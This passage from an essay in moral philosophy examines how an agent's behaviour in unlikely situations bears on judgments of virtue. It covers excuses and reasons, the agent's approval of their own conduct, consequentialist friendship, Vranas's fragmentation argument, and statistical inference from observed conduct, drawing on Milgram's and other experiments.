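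Exhaustion is less clear-cut. If the doctor forgot to mention the tumour at the end of a thirty-hour shift, she may still care a great deal about telling patients the truth. Badhwar describes an experiment in which 80 per cent of people helped an apparently injured man pick up his books, but only 15 per cent did so when a loud lawnmower was running nearby. She compares the noise to a severe headache, which can also keep a kind person from noticing that someone needs help. She is equally forgiving of people too depressed to find anything worth doing, unless a moral failing caused the depression or they wallow in it. A tired doctor deserves similar leniency, though less if she could easily have handed the patient over to a rested colleague.

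Whether panic counts against a person depends on the virtue being judged. If the patient began to cry and the doctor panicked and changed the subject, that is some evidence that she lacks courage, because courage is largely acting well when afraid. It is weaker evidence against her honesty if she wanted him to know and was ashamed that she hadn't told him. But if she did this with every patient who cried, her honesty would be of little use to them.

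Indifference counts against the doctor most directly. If the clinic was about to close and she didn't care whether the patient ever found out, she lacked both the concern for the truth that honesty involves and the concern for him that kindness involves. Badhwar also doesn't excuse malice, bad principles or weakness of will. A doctor who knows she ought to tell a patient but puts it off because she is late for a film is at fault for her weakness, even if she isn't a dishonest person.

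### When there is more than one explanation

An excuse helps only if it explains the failure. Cullity (1995), in *Moral character and the iteration problem*, imagines someone faced with an enormous number of dying people, each of whom he could save in a few minutes. After he has given up enough of his time, it isn't callous to stop. But suppose a racist has given up just as much, and then refuses to save the next person because that person is black. He acts callously even if he also believes, reasonably, that he has already done enough. Similarly, the doctor may be exhausted and also not care. We can imagine her after a good night's sleep, and if she still wouldn't tell the patient, exhaustion was not the main problem.

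Milgram's experiments are a difficult case because his subjects may have had several reasons for continuing. Cullity takes the results to show that obedience can make people who aren't callous do callous things. Badhwar suspects that some of the obedient subjects suffered from weakness of will, timidity or a weak sense of justice. In interviews after the first four experiments, the obedient subjects assigned an average of only 36 per cent of the responsibility to themselves, and 25 per cent to the learner who had apparently received the shocks. They may have blamed others afterwards just to feel better. Their behaviour during the session is more revealing. Some subjects asked who would be responsible if the learner came to harm, and carried on after the experimenter said that only he would be. His answer took away their fear of blame, but the learner was in as much danger as before. If they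 had been hesitating because of that fear, their concern for the learner was not enough to stop them.

The reasons condition also helps with the doctor who would lie about a scan to save her child. Badhwar notes that Aristotle makes allowances for situations that "overstrain human nature", such as when a man does something shameful because a tyrant threatens his family. This is more lenient than Aristotle's claim that a good person will never do hateful acts. Badhwar, following Shane Drefcinski, thinks Aristotle describes both an ideal of virtue and a more realistic version. On the realistic version, the doctor's lie would hardly count against her honesty, because she would lie out of love for her child rather than indifference to her patient.

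A doctor who would lie to protect her child from a threat would have just as good an excuse if people threatened the child every month. A doctor who would lie to protect her savings has a much worse reason, even if nobody ever threatens them. So the probability of a threat can't be what makes one lie more forgivable than the other.

### Whether praise depends on other situations

Philosophers disagree more about whether a good act deserves less praise if the agent would have acted badly in other situations. Hurka holds that the virtue of an act depends on the agent's motive at the time. He imagines a military committee considering a medal for a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He says it would be obnoxious to withhold the medal because the soldier might have been acting out of character. Julia Markovits gives the example of a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life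 to rescue strangers, but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the same moment. She thinks he deserves no less credit for the rescue.

Fearnley agrees with Arpaly and Markovits that people deserve praise for doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. But she thinks they must also be likely to do it for those reasons in other circumstances, since otherwise their good behaviour is partly an accident. In her example, Kirke and Lola each give a £500 bonus to charity. Suppose Kirke's desire to help has a strength of 50 and his desire to keep the money a strength of 49, so he spends hours pacing before he gives it away. Lola's desire to help has a strength of 40, but nothing opposes it and she gives at once. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder judge how much praise someone deserves by the strength of the good desire that shows in the act, which would favour Kirke. Fearnley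 finds this hard to accept. She would give Kirke little praise if he would have kept the money had he been hungry or irritable.

Fearnley counts only "normal" situations, meaning those that fit both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. She supports this with another character, Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity but would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start. This hardly makes Aisha less admirable, even though a loose shoelace could have caused the break. Broken ankles at the starting line are unusual, whereas journalists often criticise politicians and are supposed to scrutinise them. An agent deserves praise only if she would act well in a moderate range of normal situations, and she deserves more praise the wider that range is. On this test, the shopkeeper's treatment of the tourist counts against him, because shops often have customers who don't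 know the prices.

Like the formula for weighted reliability, this method gives little or no weight to remote scenarios, but it counts good behaviour only when the agent has the right reasons for it. It is also less exact. Fearnley doesn't say how many situations are enough, and suspects that a precise number would be an illusion. She also doesn't say what to do when the two kinds of normality conflict, as they would in a resort where every shop overcharged tourists.

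Fearnley and Hurka disagree less than it may seem. Hurka accepts that a motive can be strong or weak, provided its strength is a fact about the person at the time he acts. Fearnley uses imagined situations as an "epistemic tool" for finding out how robust the actual motive is, and doesn't think they give an act its worth. Both could therefore award the medal to a soldier who had always been timid, if his desire to save his comrades was powerful when he jumped. They would find it harder to agree about Kirke, because his desire to help was strong but only just outweighed his opposing motives.

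Some philosophers, including Herman, Markovits and Isserow, object that counterfactual tests measure the agent's character and not the worth of the act. If they are right, the tests are less useful for deciding who deserves credit for an act, but this is no reason to stop using them to judge whether someone has a virtue.

### Schindler

Sorensen asks whether Oskar Schindler, the German factory owner who saved hundreds of Jewish workers, deserves less admiration if there are few other situations in which he would have saved them. Some evidence suggests that his motives were fragile. He loved risk before and after the war, and Sorensen wonders whether he would have seen the rescue through if it had been dull. Schindler also began as a war profiteer, and seems to have acted partly from fear of being found complicit after the war. His estranged wife said in 1973 that he had done nothing remarkable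 before the war or since. But he was far more generous than most people around him, and many of those he rescued seem to have believed that he would have helped them in other circumstances too.

Sorensen concludes that these doubts reduce the praise Schindler deserves but do not cancel it, partly because he gives actual conduct special weight. He also argues that what people would have done matters even when they have done nothing. In his example, Xavier and Yves both see a drowning toddler, and neither attempts a rescue, which would be extremely dangerous and unlikely to succeed. Xavier would try in every other reasonably similar situation, whereas Yves would not try even if it took only a moment's effort. Few people would think them equally admirable, although they have done exactly the same thing.

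Schindler's love of risk makes his case unusual. Danger normally makes a rescue better evidence of compassion, because most people have to overcome their fear. But danger may have attracted Schindler, which would have given him another motive. We can test his compassion by imagining a rescue that needed only months of tedious paperwork. If he would have lost interest, his compassion was weaker than the real rescue suggests.

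Sorensen also faults Schindler for needing a moral awakening, since in many similar situations nothing would have awakened him. This is less convincing, because the fact that he could easily have remained a profiteer doesn't show that his concern for his workers was weak once he had it. Sorensen allows that Schindler might do better if we judged how his motives changed over time.

### Unknown reasons, or none

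Judging people by their reasons assumes that they act for reasons someone could discover. Situationists object that people often don't know why they act, or act for no reason at all. Studies have found that people are more helpful in a pleasant environment, such as one that smells of freshly baked bread. Few would mention the smell if asked why they helped, and it isn't a reason to help anyone. The philosopher Mark Alfano argues that such influences are harder for virtue ethics to explain than temptations or bad reasons, because temptations and bad reasons are still reasons for acting.

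Badhwar replies that a pleasant smell may supplement people's reasons without replacing them. Most people have a standing reason to help someone in need when it costs them little. A good mood may make them more likely to notice the need, as good light would, but they still help because the person needs it. If the mood makes them want to help more, that may be a sign of kindness, since happy people often want others to be happy too. But Badhwar adds that the good mood must not be essential, so a kind person must also help often enough when her mood is neutral or bad.

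This reply shows that the experiments are compatible with people having good reasons, but not that people have them. The lawnmower result is awkward for Badhwar because the drop from 80 to 15 per cent suggests that about two-thirds of people would help in the quiet but not in the noise. She can say that the noise distracted them. But if pleasant conditions never cast doubt on someone's kindness and unpleasant ones always excuse a failure to help, no result could show that a person lacked kindness. Her condition about neutral and bad moods avoids this problem, but to apply it we would have to see the same person on many occasions, at home as well as on the street.

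Badhwar also says that people may need time to work out their reasons. If they never do, changing the circumstances can be more informative than asking them. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter sat in the learner's chair and an apparently ordinary man gave the orders. Every subject stopped as soon as the experimenter shouted to be let out, yet none of them thought afterwards that the experimenter's status had affected what they did. In another version, the man in the chair was again an experimenter, but a second experimenter gave the orders, and 65 per cent of subjects went on to the end. The comparison suggests that the authority of the person giving the orders made the difference, whatever the subjects believed. But each man took part in only one version, so the comparison is much better evidence of what influenced the group than of what influenced any one of them.

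## Whether the agent approves of what it would do

People who would fail for the same reason can still judge the failure differently. Suppose the secret police are looking for Rosa, and her friends Frank and Walter both know where she is hiding. Each would give up her address under torture, simply to stop the pain. The police have never heard of either man, so this will almost certainly never happen. Frank is ashamed of what he would do. Walter thinks it would be sensible, because no friendship is worth that much pain, and he wouldn't feel bad afterwards.

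The two men are equally likely to betray Rosa, and from the same motive. Under the approval condition, it also matters whether a person endorses or rejects what they would do, so the imagined betrayal counts more against Walter.

The main reason is that torture would explain the betrayal but not Walter's opinion of it. Almost anyone might give in under torture, so the fact that Frank would do so reveals little about how much he cares about Rosa. Walter holds his opinion now, at home and in no pain. We can give little weight to what he would do under torture because it is so unlikely to happen, but that is no reason to ignore what he already thinks.

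Walter's opinion may also affect what he does in more likely situations. If he would give Rosa up without regret to escape great pain, he might do the same to keep his job. He sees nothing to guard against, but Frank has a reason to take precautions and could ask Rosa not to tell him her next address.

A defender of the probabilistic account could say that only these differences in likely behaviour matter. Suppose Walter's opinion applies only to torture and will never affect anything else he does. That opinion would then count much less against him, so the defender is largely right. But Rosa could still reasonably be hurt to learn of it. If virtue involves favouring good things in attitude as well as in action, as Adams holds, Walter is a slightly worse friend than Frank even if they never behave differently.

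Both attitudes are easy to misread. Walter approves in the relevant sense only if he sees nothing to regret. If he only means that nobody could blame him, Frank might agree and still hate the thought of betraying Rosa. Frank's shame counts in his favour only if it is about Rosa. If he is ashamed because he likes to think of himself as tough, we learn nothing about his friendship from it.

### Approval before, during and after

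Frank could judge the betrayal differently before, during and after it. His judgment beforehand is usually the best guide to his present values, because he can think calmly then. But disapproving of an imaginary betrayal is easy, so his disapproval is more convincing if he has acted on it, for instance by asking not to know the address.

His thoughts during the torture would be much weaker evidence of his character. He might tell himself that Rosa has surely moved by now only because he is desperate for an excuse to talk. Approval during the act is better evidence in milder circumstances. If a man tells Rosa's secrets at a party and enjoys the attention, pain doesn't explain his enjoyment.

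Regret afterwards can also be evidence. *Situationism, going mental, and modal akrasia*, a defence of virtue ethics against Doris, holds that a weak-willed person's remorse shows that he, unlike a vicious person, judged correctly and failed only to act on his judgement. But some people feel remorse only because they were caught, and people who have done something terrible have a motive to decide that it was all right. If Frank betrayed Rosa and gradually persuaded himself that he had been sensible, this would show what he had become, but not that he was indifferent to her before his arrest.

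### A friend who accepts a condition

Timing also matters in a debate about friendship and consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Bernard Williams complained that consequentialism and Kantian ethics both make people consult a theory before putting a friend ahead of a stranger, which he called "one thought too many". Kristjánsson (2020) explains in *Filtering Friendship through Phronesis* that, on the standard reading, Williams objects to stopping at the moment of decision to think about what is permissible. On this reading, someone who had thought such choices through beforehand would escape the complaint.

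In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a consequentialist who does most of this thinking beforehand. Railton begins with John, who says he looks after his wife, Anne, because people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and he knows her needs best. Anne might be hurt that John doesn't seem to do it for her sake. Another husband, Juan, says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. He adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like his and Linda's, but only after a friend asks about the needier people he could help.

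In Railton's example, Juan doesn't ordinarily look after Linda in order to do what is right. But he would try to lead a different sort of life if he came to think that his present one was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition. He compares people like Juan to a tennis player whose obsession with winning makes him play badly, and who improves by learning to love the game for its own sake. The player really does love the game, even though he would have given up this approach if it hadn't worked.

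Juan's reasons are far better than Walter's, but he too accepts in advance that he would give someone up in some circumstances. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton improves the consequentialist's motives but overlooks the part of the problem that lies in the dispositions governing the relationship. They hold that these dispositions help to determine what kind of relationship it is.

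Suppose Victor has lunch with a colleague every day but would stop if the colleague lost his influence in the firm. Victor enjoys the lunches and never thinks about influence while he is eating, but most people would say that he isn't really a friend, even if the colleague's position were secure until retirement. If Cocking and Oakley are right, a consequentialist's friendships have a similar defect from the start, however unlikely it is that she will ever have to end one. A probabilistic account would leave out this defect because it measures only how likely she is to leave.

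In *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, Woodcock (2010) describes two related objections. William Wilcox doubts that anyone could psychologically combine such a condition with the strong commitment that friendship requires. Badhwar thinks it is logically inconsistent to justify friendships by their usefulness and also value friends as ends in themselves. These critics object to the structure of the consequentialist's commitment. As Woodcock points out, none of them tries to identify the point at which she would leave.

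### The consequentialist's reply

Railton had already answered part of this objection. Someone can value a person for their own sake without putting that person ahead of everything else. A man may be committed in this way to both his wife and his child, though he could put at most one of them first if their needs conflicted. Railton sums up the point as "Contingency is not expendability". He grants that it probably matters what a commitment depends on. Juan's commitment depends on his moral character, and people often care about the moral character of those they love.

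Aristotle would have agreed that friendship should have limits. Kristjánsson quotes his remark that people who "give everything to one whom they love are good-for-nothing people". Kristjánsson argues that virtue ethics also requires an extra thought, since practical wisdom has to settle conflicts between friendship and other virtues. If so, a critic can't object to consequentialism merely because it sets conditions on friendship.

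Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, replies more directly to Cocking and Oakley. A consequentialist ready to drop each friend as soon as the friendship stopped being optimal would have only alienated relationships. If real friendships are worth having, the consequentialist should develop a general disposition towards friendship, and be ready to change it only if the disposition itself stops being for the best. According to Woodcock, Mason's example is Sam, who contracts a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar. In ordinary circumstances Sam would not leave a friend just because he could do more good elsewhere.

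Mason's reading has some support in Railton's text, since Juan's condition concerns his whole way of life rather than Linda in particular. But it makes friends too loyal. Robert Card, whom Woodcock quotes, imagines a friend who tries to draw him into crime and drug use. On Mason's account, Card could end the friendship only by giving up his disposition to have friends at all. Woodcock adds a friend who wants help embezzling money from innocent investors. Woodcock recommends that consequentialists reconsider particular friendships often enough to avoid indefensible loyalty, but not so often that they lose the capacity for commitment. He admits that this is hard and offers no simple rule.

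Consequentialists can also deny that their theory needs repair. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, holds that all the arguments against consequentialist friendship fail, and that the theory encourages its reasonable followers to be "tremendously good friends". Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, call a theory alienating if accepting it inhibits someone from participating fittingly in an ideal such as friendship. By this definition, if accepting consequentialism made someone hold back from her friends, she could be a bad friend even if she never abandoned them.

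Cocking and Oakley are right that a condition can spoil a friendship without ever being met, as Victor's lunches show, but whether it does depends on the condition. A woman who would leave a friend if he started robbing pensioners is no less his friend. But if she would leave as soon as she could do slightly more good by spending her evenings elsewhere, she treats him as replaceable. Woodcock's consequentialist is somewhere between the two, and her friends would want to know how much good it would take to make her leave.

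### Which remote scenarios are illuminating

At the end of *Diagnosing true virtue?*, Oakley returns to friendship and looks for a principled way to tell when remote scenarios can illuminate genuine friendship and genuine virtue. One principle that would fit the argument he and Cocking made earlier is that a remote scenario is illuminating when it reveals a condition the person already accepts.

Under this principle, Rosa learns something about Walter's friendship by imagining torture, because he already accepts that he would give her up to avoid pain. She learns little about Frank's, because he accepts no such condition and would betray her only because he broke. People can also accept a condition without ever putting it into words, as Victor does if he would drop his colleague without a qualm.

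The principle is not enough on its own, because what people accept may differ from what they would do. Juan might sincerely believe that he would leave Linda if morality required it, and then find that he couldn't. Asking only what he accepts would make his marriage seem less secure than it is. Accepting a condition is also not always a fault, so someone still has to judge whether the condition is bad.

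### Huckleberry Finn and the wrong kind of conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy from a slave state, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to report Jim, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong, though he realises he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Later he writes a letter to tell the owner where Jim is, but then remembers how good Jim has been to him and tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it.

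An act can show virtue even when the agent disapproves of it, as Huck's loyalty does. He protects Jim because Jim is his friend and wants to be free, and these are good reasons even though Huck thinks he ought to ignore them. A boy who reported Jim with a clear conscience would have acted worse than Huck, and his approval would have been part of what was wrong with him. Frank's shame counts in his favour because he is right that betraying Rosa would be bad, whereas Huck is ashamed because he has accepted what a slave-owning society taught him.

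But Huck's disapproval matters, because it makes his goodness less secure. Someone who thinks it wicked to help people escape slavery may not help the next person who needs it, especially if the two are not friends. Huck could be a loyal friend to Jim and still lack a broader sense of justice.

### Disapproval that never changes anything

Suppose Leo promises to visit a friend in hospital, doesn't go, and is sincerely miserable about it. He does the same the next week, and he has treated his friends like this for years. Leo has kept breaking his promises despite his shame, whereas Frank has never been in a situation where shame could have stopped him from betraying someone.

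Aristotle distinguished weak-willed people, who regret what they do, from vicious people, who do not. Leo's regret therefore makes him better than someone who thinks hospital visits are a waste of time. But he is not a reliable friend, and if his regret never leads him to ask for a lift, we can doubt how much he cares. A good explanation could change this verdict. If he is terrified of hospitals, for example, we could look at whether he telephones or writes instead.

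Self-deception is harder to detect. Another man sincerely condemns people who drop their friends in hard times, but whenever one of his friends loses a job, he decides that the friend has become boring. According to *Situationism, going mental, and modal akrasia*, in many cases of self-deception desire makes a person less sensitive to evidence before he begins to deliberate, as when someone overlooks signs of a partner's infidelity. The paper cites experiments suggesting that fear can affect even ordinary perception. For example, the more afraid people were of skateboarding down a hill, the steeper it looked to them.

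Asking this man whether he approves of abandoning friends reveals little, since he will truthfully say no. His behaviour reveals more, because he finds friends boring only after they lose their jobs. His reaction when someone points this out is also informative. If he is shocked and calls the people he dropped, his disapproval was real but misdirected. If he admits the pattern and continues, he approves of it in practice, even if he says otherwise.

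### People who could not see that they could stop

"Akrasia" is the Greek word for weakness of will. The philosopher Donald Davidson defines akratic action as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that the other would be better. *Situationism, going mental, and modal akrasia* adds a variety, modal akrasia, in which a person knows what she ought to do but lacks the belief that she can do it, because emotion prevents her from seeing this. "Modal" refers to what is possible for her.

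The paper suggests that many of Milgram's subjects were in this state. An observer described a confident businessman who within 20 minutes was twitching and stuttering. He muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", yet he obeyed to the end. Another subject kept repeating that the experiment had to go on, as if no human being could stop it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett speculate that most subjects would have stopped if there had been a big red button to end the experiment. According to the paper, if character consists mainly of the dispositions involved in deliberation, Milgram's results don't show that these subjects' characters were inconsistent.

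This explanation fits the version in which two other "teachers" refused and few subjects went to the end, since watching someone refuse can show a person that refusing is possible. But seeing others refuse may instead have made the subjects less afraid of the experimenter, or more ashamed to continue. The red button is only a guess, and a man who mutters that he wants to stop may still believe, at some level, that he can.

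The explanation also makes character harder to observe. If emotion intervened before the businessman could act on his judgement, his obedience is weak evidence that he lacked compassion, but the session also provides little evidence that he had it. In a note, the paper accepts the general point that the more such early processes drive behaviour, the less is known about deliberation.

People can do something about this kind of blindness. In one study the paper cites, people who had seen a film or lecture about how groups discourage helping were more likely to help in a later staged emergency. So someone who knows he freezes in front of authority and does nothing about it has less of an excuse than the businessman did.

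### Applying all three to one case

Someone judging the doctor who would lie about a scan if anyone threatened her savings could first consider how likely such a threat is. It will almost certainly never come, so her willingness to lie in that situation hardly affects how far her patients can rely on her. If she would probably lie in ordinary consultations too, they would have good reason not to trust her, even without considering the threat.

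Her reasons also matter. If she would act out of panic, we could infer little about her honesty. But if she puts her savings ahead of her patient's need for the truth, that priority could also affect her decisions on an ordinary day, perhaps when the treatment that pays her best is not the one the patient needs.

We should consider her approval last, because we can't interpret it without knowing what she would do and why. If her priorities appal her, and she has arranged for a colleague to give patients their results whenever her money is at stake, her honesty has a weak point, but she is trying to guard against it. If she thinks any sensible person would put their savings first, we should be much less willing to call her honest, even if she has told the truth for thirty years. If we started with approval, we would be too hard on Huck and too easy on the man who keeps finding his friends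 boring.

When probability, reasons and approval conflict, it helps to ask what the judgement is for. Probability matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, so Leo's friend should not count on a visit, however sorry Leo will be. Reasons usually matter more than approval in judging what someone is like, because people can be wrong about their own conduct, as Huck was. Approval matters most when two people would fail only in remote situations and for the same reasons, as with Frank and Walter.

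Sometimes the best answer is a description rather than a yes or no. Rosa can rely on Walter in almost any situation she is likely to face, but he would give her up under torture and not be sorry. That description is more useful to her than calling him loyal or disloyal, and she may well decide not to tell either man her next address.

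## What observed behaviour shows about situations never observed

Rosa can compare Frank and Walter because the example stipulates what each man would do under torture. Nobody knows this about a real friend. The doctor's colleague has watched her for twenty years, mostly in ordinary consultations, and has to infer how she would act in other situations. Vranas, who described the rescuer in the swindling case as "indeterminate", doubts that anyone can infer very much. He argues in one paper that most people have no overall moral character, and in another that we can't identify the few who do.

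### Mixed people

In *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, Vranas calls people fragmented if they would behave deplorably in a long and varied list of situations and admirably in another such list. Deplorable behaviour is seriously blameworthy and admirable behaviour is highly praiseworthy, so snapping at a waiter or holding a door open doesn't count. His premises are that most people are fragmented, and that a fragmented person is not good, bad or anything in between. If both are true, most people have no place on the scale from good to bad, however much we find out about them.

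His evidence of deplorable behaviour comes from Milgram's experiments and from the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues paid students to play guards or prisoners. The guards humiliated the prisoners and sometimes refused to let them empty the buckets they had to use as toilets at night.

Other experiments found most people behaving admirably. At Florida State University, students saw a technician collapse, apparently from an electric shock. All but one helped, and about 71 per cent of the helpers pulled him away from the equipment, though they might have been electrocuted. On a beach, a woman asked the person on the next blanket to watch her things, and a man then walked off with her radio. All ten people she had asked ran after him and stopped him. When she had asked only for a light, 4 out of 36 people did. Seeing one of the ten chase the thief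 would therefore have shown more about the effect of a promise than about that person's courage.

No one took part in all these experiments, so Vranas has to estimate how many people would behave both deplorably and admirably. Averaging the results, he finds that 82 per cent behaved deplorably and 69 per cent admirably. Even if the same people behaved in these ways every time, at least 51 per cent would be in both groups, since 82 and 69 add up to 151. He thinks it more likely that different people do so in different situations, which would make both groups larger and raise the minimum overlap to about 71 per cent.

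The 82 per cent figure is the weakest part of this estimate. It averages 64 per cent for Milgram's subjects with 100 per cent for the Stanford guards, although a few of the guards did small favours for prisoners and avoided harassing them. Using Milgram's figure alone lowers the minimum overlap from 51 to 33 per cent. A handful of experiments is also a small basis for conclusions about a long and varied list of situations. Vranas has good evidence that many people are fragmented, but weaker evidence that most are.

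For his other premise, he compares a model spouse and parent who tyrannises employees with a model employer who tyrannises the family. Neither seems better overall. He then compares any fragmented person with an imagined bad person who behaves deplorably where the fragmented person is admirable, and unremarkably where the fragmented person is deplorable. Each is much better than the other in many situations, so again neither is better overall. But a good or even a middling person must be better than every bad one, so the fragmented person is neither good nor middling. A similar comparison with a good person shows that the fragmented person isn't bad either.

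Vranas himself raises the most awkward counterexample, "Schitler", who has millions of people murdered but behaves admirably in countless other situations. On this argument Schitler isn't bad, which Vranas admits is counterintuitive. His fallback is that extremely deplorable people are bad and only other fragmented people are indeterminate. Most of us would still be indeterminate, but Vranas would then be conceding that some wrongs are serious enough to make a fragmented person bad. A critic can ask why less serious wrongs couldn't do the same, or why very great goodness couldn't make such a person good.

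Others object that only everyday conduct should count. Vranas asked 32 psychology students to suppose that their best friend would inexcusably refuse them easy help in a very unlikely situation, such as a flood or a war. Twenty-six said this would matter to their view of the friend's character, and about half of those thought it mattered more than the friend's admirable everyday behaviour. The survey was small and can't show that the students were right, but it suggests that the probabilistic account, which discounts a failure because it is improbable, conflicts with how many people think about their friends.

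### Why a long acquaintance may not help

Vranas (2009), in *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, argues that even if most people are fragmented, we can almost never identify the exceptions. Most people don't have green eyes either, but we can easily tell who does. Vranas thinks good character is more like a winning lottery ticket. Most tickets lose, and knowing that yours has an even number hardly changes the odds. Similarly, he thinks we should start by assuming that any given person is probably fragmented, and that what we know about them should almost never change that probability much. If so, we are almost never justified in calling someone a good or a bad person, though we may happen to be right.

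He applies this conclusion to overall verdicts, not to single traits such as honesty, but some of his evidence concerns honesty. Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty in schoolchildren had a weak average correlation with one another, about .26. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of .26 would mean that a child who cheated on one had a 63 per cent chance of cheating on the other, compared with 37 per cent for a child who didn't. Other studies found average correlations of .19 for students' punctuality and .05 for friendliness.

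Vranas accepts that we predict our friends' behaviour quite well, but says this is because people behave similarly when the same situation recurs, and we see our friends in only a few recurring situations. The colleague's twenty years of ordinary consultations are an example. We may also generalise too quickly. Ratti, in *Virtue Ethics, Exemplars, and Social Psychology*, cites the psychologist Ziva Kunda for the claim that people who find even a little consistency in someone's behaviour tend to attribute a robust trait to that person.

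The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that a single act measures a trait as poorly as a single test question measures intelligence, and that we should average many acts. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at *r*, average behaviour over two separate sets of *K* situations correlates at *Kr*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). With *r* = .26 and 23 situations in each set, the correlation between the averages is .89.

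Vranas objects that some pairs of situations are more alike than others. Suppose honesty in one school situation has a correlation of .3 with honesty in another, but only .1 with honesty at parties. Then the correlation between honesty at school and honesty at parties can't rise above one third, however many situations we average. He also cites averages from the third volume of Hartshorne's study, published in 1930, where correlations between honesty and other qualities, such as cooperation and persistence, ranged from about .05 to .36. These support his doubts about overall goodness but don't show that honesty itself is inconsistent.

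His claim that we should treat a person's acts in different situations as approximately independent is therefore too strong for honesty, where one act is at least modest evidence about another. Westra argues in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* that ordinary judgements of character pick out real psychological properties, though our standards for virtue and vice have a restricted social scope. If calling the doctor kind mainly describes how she treats the people around her, her colleague may well be justified in doing so. But this narrower claim implies less about situations outside that circle.

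United States federal courts generally don't allow evidence of someone's character to prove that they acted in character on a particular occasion. Smith and Gardiner (2021), in *Opacity of Character*, argue that the replies defenders of virtue usually give to situationism support this rule. If virtues are rare, narrow or in conflict with one another, or depend on how the agent sees her reasons, a jury would need to know a great deal before it could infer what she did from her character.

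### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the colleague observes 300 of the doctor's consultations and never catches her in a lie. If she lied in 1 per cent of consultations, the chance of 300 truthful ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and it would be lower if she lied more often. Statisticians would therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that she lies in less than about 1 per cent of consultations. As a rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* observations without a failure is 3/*n*.

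The amount of evidence needed depends on the virtue. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, distinguishes high-fidelity virtues such as honesty, which require near-perfect consistency, from low-fidelity ones such as generosity, for which it is enough to be much more consistent than we would expect of someone without the trait. Twenty observations without a failure rule out failure rates above about 14 per cent. That might be enough to call someone generous but not to call them honest, because someone who lied one time in ten could have the same record.

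The calculation assumes that the 300 consultations are independent, that they are typical of her work, and that the colleague would notice any lie. If he would notice only one in ten lies, the same record is compatible with her lying in nearly 10 per cent of consultations. If she is more careful when he is in the room, the record mainly shows how she behaves when he is there.

Even a perfect observer would learn almost nothing about behaviour in rare situations. If an extreme threat occurs in one consultation in 10,000, the chance that any of the 300 includes one is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. A doctor who always lied under threat, and never otherwise, would have a perfect record 97 per cent of the time. To put the same 1 per cent limit on how often she lies under threat, the colleague would have to see her tell the truth under about 300 threats, which would take around a thousand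 years at 3,000 consultations a year.

Under the probabilistic account, unobserved situations hardly matter, because a situation too rare to observe is usually too rare to affect the score much. Under the strict test, no record could justify calling the doctor honest, because no record could include every situation that counts.

### What one extreme test reveals

Occasionally someone does face an extreme test. In an invented example, suppose the colleague thinks the doctor is as likely to have the relevant virtue as to lack it. Suppose also that half of virtuous people would fail the test, and 80 per cent of others. Out of 100 virtuous people and 100 others, 50 virtuous people and 80 others would fail, so if the doctor fails, the probability that she is virtuous drops to 50/130, or 38 per cent. The remaining 50 virtuous people and 20 others would pass, so if she passes, the probability rises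 to 50/70, or 71 per cent.

Passing changes the colleague's opinion by 21 points and failing by 12, because 130 of the 200 people would fail and only 70 would pass, so a pass is more surprising. With an easy test, failing changes the opinion more. If 1 per cent of virtuous people and 10 per cent of others would fail, passing raises the probability that someone is virtuous from 50 to 52 per cent, while failing lowers it to 9 per cent. A doctor who lies to a patient for no reason on a quiet morning therefore gives stronger evidence of bad character than one who lies under a threat that would make most people lie.

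Before the Stanford prison experiment, a group of undergraduates who lived in a house dedicated to nonviolence ran a weekend simulation in which they divided themselves into guards and prisoners. Some of the prisoners then ended long friendships with guards who they thought had shown their true selves. They seem to have overlooked the possibility that most people would have behaved as the guards did. If so, the prisoners had learned little that set these friends apart from anyone else, including themselves.

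The result also depends on how common virtue is. If only one person in ten has the virtue, passing the first test raises the probability that someone has it to 22 per cent. Someone who thinks virtue is a rare ideal therefore shouldn't attribute it to a person after a single heroic act.

The assumption that half of virtuous people would fail is harder to justify. A defender of the strict test would put that figure at zero, and a single failure would then prove that the doctor lacked the virtue. We can't settle this by counting how many virtuous people fail, because we would first have to agree on who is virtuous.

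### Asking people what they would do

Most people have never faced an extreme test, but they are usually willing to say how they would behave in one. Milgram's surveys give little reason to believe them. Nobody who predicted their own behaviour expected to go beyond 300 volts, but most of the subjects in his 1963 experiment did. When everyone predicts that they would stop, the prediction doesn't help identify those who would. If the doctor says she would never give in to a threat, and every other doctor says the same, her colleague should be no more confident in her than before.

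People were hardly more realistic about others. The Yale students underestimated how many would go to 450 volts by a factor of more than fifty. Milgram's experiment is famous partly because the result was so surprising, so it probably exaggerates how bad such forecasts usually are. People probably do better with situations they know, as when someone who has often had to give patients bad news predicts how she will do it next time.

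Personality tests have not been much more useful in extreme situations. Vranas reports that Bibb Latané and John Darley's measures of traits such as alienation and acceptance of social responsibility did not predict who would help in an emergency. A review of the research on obedience found that some traits predicted obedience, but it also found contradictory and weak results. Someone who wants to know what they would do in an experiment like Milgram's should probably start from what most subjects did, and then look for evidence that they differ from those subjects.

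### Staging the situation

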